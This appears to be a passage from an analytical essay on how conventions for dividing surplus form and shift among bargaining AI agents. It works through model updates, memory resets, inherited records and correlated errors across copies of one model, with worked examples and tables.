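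Suppose all agents built on model X open with one demand and all agents built on model Y open with another. The agents start with empty memories, make no errors and learn by the tag model's rule after their opening demand. Every agent also meets the other group at the same pace. These opening demands can then decide the convention.

| X opens with | Y opens with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | Equal shares from the first bargain |
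| High | Low | X gets 70 and Y gets 30 from the first bargain onwards |
| High | Middle | One failed bargain, then two in which X gets 50 and Y gets 30, then equal shares |
| Middle | Low | X gets 50 and Y gets 30, then a failed bargain, then 50 and 30 again, then equal shares |
| High | High | Both demand High, then both demand Low, and so on for seven bargains |

Only an opening of High against Low produces the unequal convention directly. When the openings only lean that way, the agents correct themselves within three bargains. In the last row, ties in the agents' expected payoffs break at random after the seventh bargain, so if they ever settle on 70/30, each side is equally likely to get the larger share.

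These corrections happen only if both models learn. A model that kept to a modest demand as rigidly as some of Huynh and colleagues' models kept to their usual contributions would be open to exploitation. If it demanded only Low or Middle, its opponents would do best by demanding High once more than 5/7 of its demands were Low, which corresponds to an average demand below about 36 percent. Anthropic's range of 32 to 41 percent includes values above and below that threshold. Affonso's models could ask for any share, so a rival could do even better by asking for exactly what a modest agent left.

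### An update that ends a convention and one that installs it

Suppose each agent remembers ten demands from the other group and dark agents get 70 from light ones. The light agents' developer then releases a version that always demands Middle. After two such demands, a dark agent still expects 70 × 0.8 = 56 from High, against 50 from Middle. After three, it expects 49 from High, so it switches to Middle. In a population split evenly between the tags, three encounters with the other group take about six periods. Errors alone did not end such divisions in much longer simulations.

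Suppose the two groups share equally and the dark agents' developer releases a version that always demands High. After four High demands, a light agent expects 50 × 0.6 = 30 from Middle, the same as from Low, and chooses between them at random. After the fifth, it expects only 25 from Middle, so it always demands Low. Both results follow from the tipping shares of 2/7 and 2/5.

The new version has to persist a little longer for the agents to keep the new terms on their own. Asking for half becomes the best reply for light agents only once they remember at least seven Middle demands, and asking for 70 becomes the best reply for dark agents only once they remember at least eight Low demands.

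| | Ending a 70/30 split | Installing a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| What the update does | Light agents always demand Middle | Dark agents always demand High |
| Encounters before the other side gives way | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Encounters before the new convention holds without the update | 10 | 12 or 13 |
| Cost to each updated agent in failed bargains | 90 | 200 to 250 |
| Gain per bargain afterwards | 20 | 20 |
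| Further bargains needed to recover the cost | 5 | 10 to 13 |

Ending the inequality is quicker and involves smaller losses, but neither change involves large losses for an agent that bargains every hour. Developers could cause either change without intending to. A version trained to concede less, or to press harder for its clients, would have the same effect as long as it held firm to its demands.

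Neither update works if the other side's developer also holds firm, and a partial rollout can fail too. If only one light agent in ten has the new version, a dark agent has about a 7 percent chance of remembering three or more Middles. Nearly all the dark agents would then keep demanding 70, and most of the updated light agents' bargains would fail. Their operators would see these failures in their own figures and might well return to the old version.

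### What outlasts an update

A convention is stored partly in the model's weights and partly in whatever the agents, their clients and their counterparts have written down. Most of those records stay in place when a developer replaces the model.

Whether a convention survives retraining depends mostly on what the other side remembers. Suppose the light agents' new version starts with an empty memory and no firm default, while the dark agents remember everything. In its first bargain with a dark agent, a light agent makes some demand and sees a demand for 70. Its memory of dark agents now holds only that High demand, so it demands 30 from its second bargain on. The dark agents have seen at most a few unusual demands, too few to change what they demand. Clearing one side's memory therefore restores the old convention almost at once. The new opening demands determine the outcome only if both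 sides are reset or the new version does not adapt to the demands it meets.

A new model can also inherit its predecessor's records. If a dark agent's stored notes include "light agents accept 30", the next version reads them before its first bargain. Chen's scripted histories are the closest test of this. When the history showed groups favouring themselves, GPT-6 Astra followed it much more than Claude Opus 5.5 did. A new version that favours equal splits might therefore continue an unequal custom or drop it, depending on how much weight it gives to precedent. But neither Chen, Lee nor Affonso replaced a model partway through a run. An experimenter could test this by letting a population reach a 70/30 split, then replacing the model on one side and varying which records the new one keeps.

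Instructions also survive when a model is replaced. In its Serbian release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), OpenAI told Codex users to switch their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks to the replacement model before GPT-5.4 was removed. According to Digital Applied, a company blog, OpenAI automatically moved custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions) to GPT-5.2 when it withdrew older models in February 2026. A purchasing agent instructed to offer a certain supplier's agents no more than 30 would carry that limit from version to version without anyone reconsidering it.

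Operators may preserve a convention by testing whether a new model behaves like the old one. Anthropic advises customers to test their applications thoroughly on a new model before the old one retires. A customer that tested a firmer version for a few bargains would see three failures in a row where the old version had closed three deals, and would have good reason to add an instruction to accept 30. The firmer version would earn more in total only if the test ran for at least eight bargains.

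A label can also persist when the model behind it changes. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then refer to. If a name passes to a new model, counterparts will apply their memories of the old model to it. If a new version shows its own name, counterparts that keep separate records for each version have no expectations about it, so the opening demands matter again. Counterparts that record only the developer would treat it like the developer's other models.

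Training on past transcripts would put the convention into the model's weights. If a developer in a market with a 70/30 split trained its next model on successful deals, the training data would include thousands of examples in which the developer's own agents asked for 30 and dark agents asked for 70. The new model could then open with those terms even if every agent's memory was empty. Later training on human preferences might pull it back towards an even split, at least for the first bargain, if the pattern that Shapira and colleagues found in predictions also holds for play. That is a guess, since their study did not involve transcripts of agents bargaining with one another.

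### Errors that every copy makes

The waiting times depend on the assumption that agents err independently. One light agent's mistaken demand for half (Middle) does not make another more likely to make the same mistake, so the errors that could undo a convention coincide only by chance. The chance that all 50 light agents in the published runs demand Middle by mistake in the same period is about one in 10^59. If a single cause determined all their errors, the chance would be one in fifteen, the same as for one agent.

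Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, prove that in a broad class of games, a convention is most likely to be displaced by a run of identical mistakes, in which agents switch one after another to the same alternative. Copies of one model can produce such a run without independent errors happening to coincide, because a misleading line in a shared prompt, a flawed update or a change in how a marketplace displays its offers could lead them all to make the same wrong demand. A large population, which usually makes conventions last so long, would then not protect the convention. A long memory still would, because each counterpart has to see several of the mistakes before it changes its own demand.

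How often copies of a model err together is an empirical question. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming game, even models from different developers almost always reacted alike to the same history, but their reactions were sensible choices, so the result doesn't show that they would make the same mistakes. Copies that read different histories and sample their words at random may err separately most of the time. Shared errors would then matter mainly when something changes for all the copies at once.

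Shared changes also weaken the long-run advantage of equal shares, which exists because leaving them takes more errors than leaving an unequal split. A single update supplies all the needed errors at once in either direction, so the time a market spends at equal shares depends on how often developers release each kind of update. If updates that end an unequal split arrive four times as often as updates that install one, the market spends about four-fifths of its time at equal shares. If both kinds arrive equally often, it spends half its time there.

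Developers choose updates deliberately, and their incentives may favour equality somewhat. Hwang and Rey-Bellet found that when agents deviate only in directions that would benefit them, the long-run division is more equal than the Nash bargaining solution. A developer is likewise likely to push for changes that benefit its own agents. In the example with a memory of ten, the disadvantaged side makes up its losses about twice as fast as a side trying to seize the larger share. That advantage disappears if the dark agents' developer can withstand more failed bargains than its rival.
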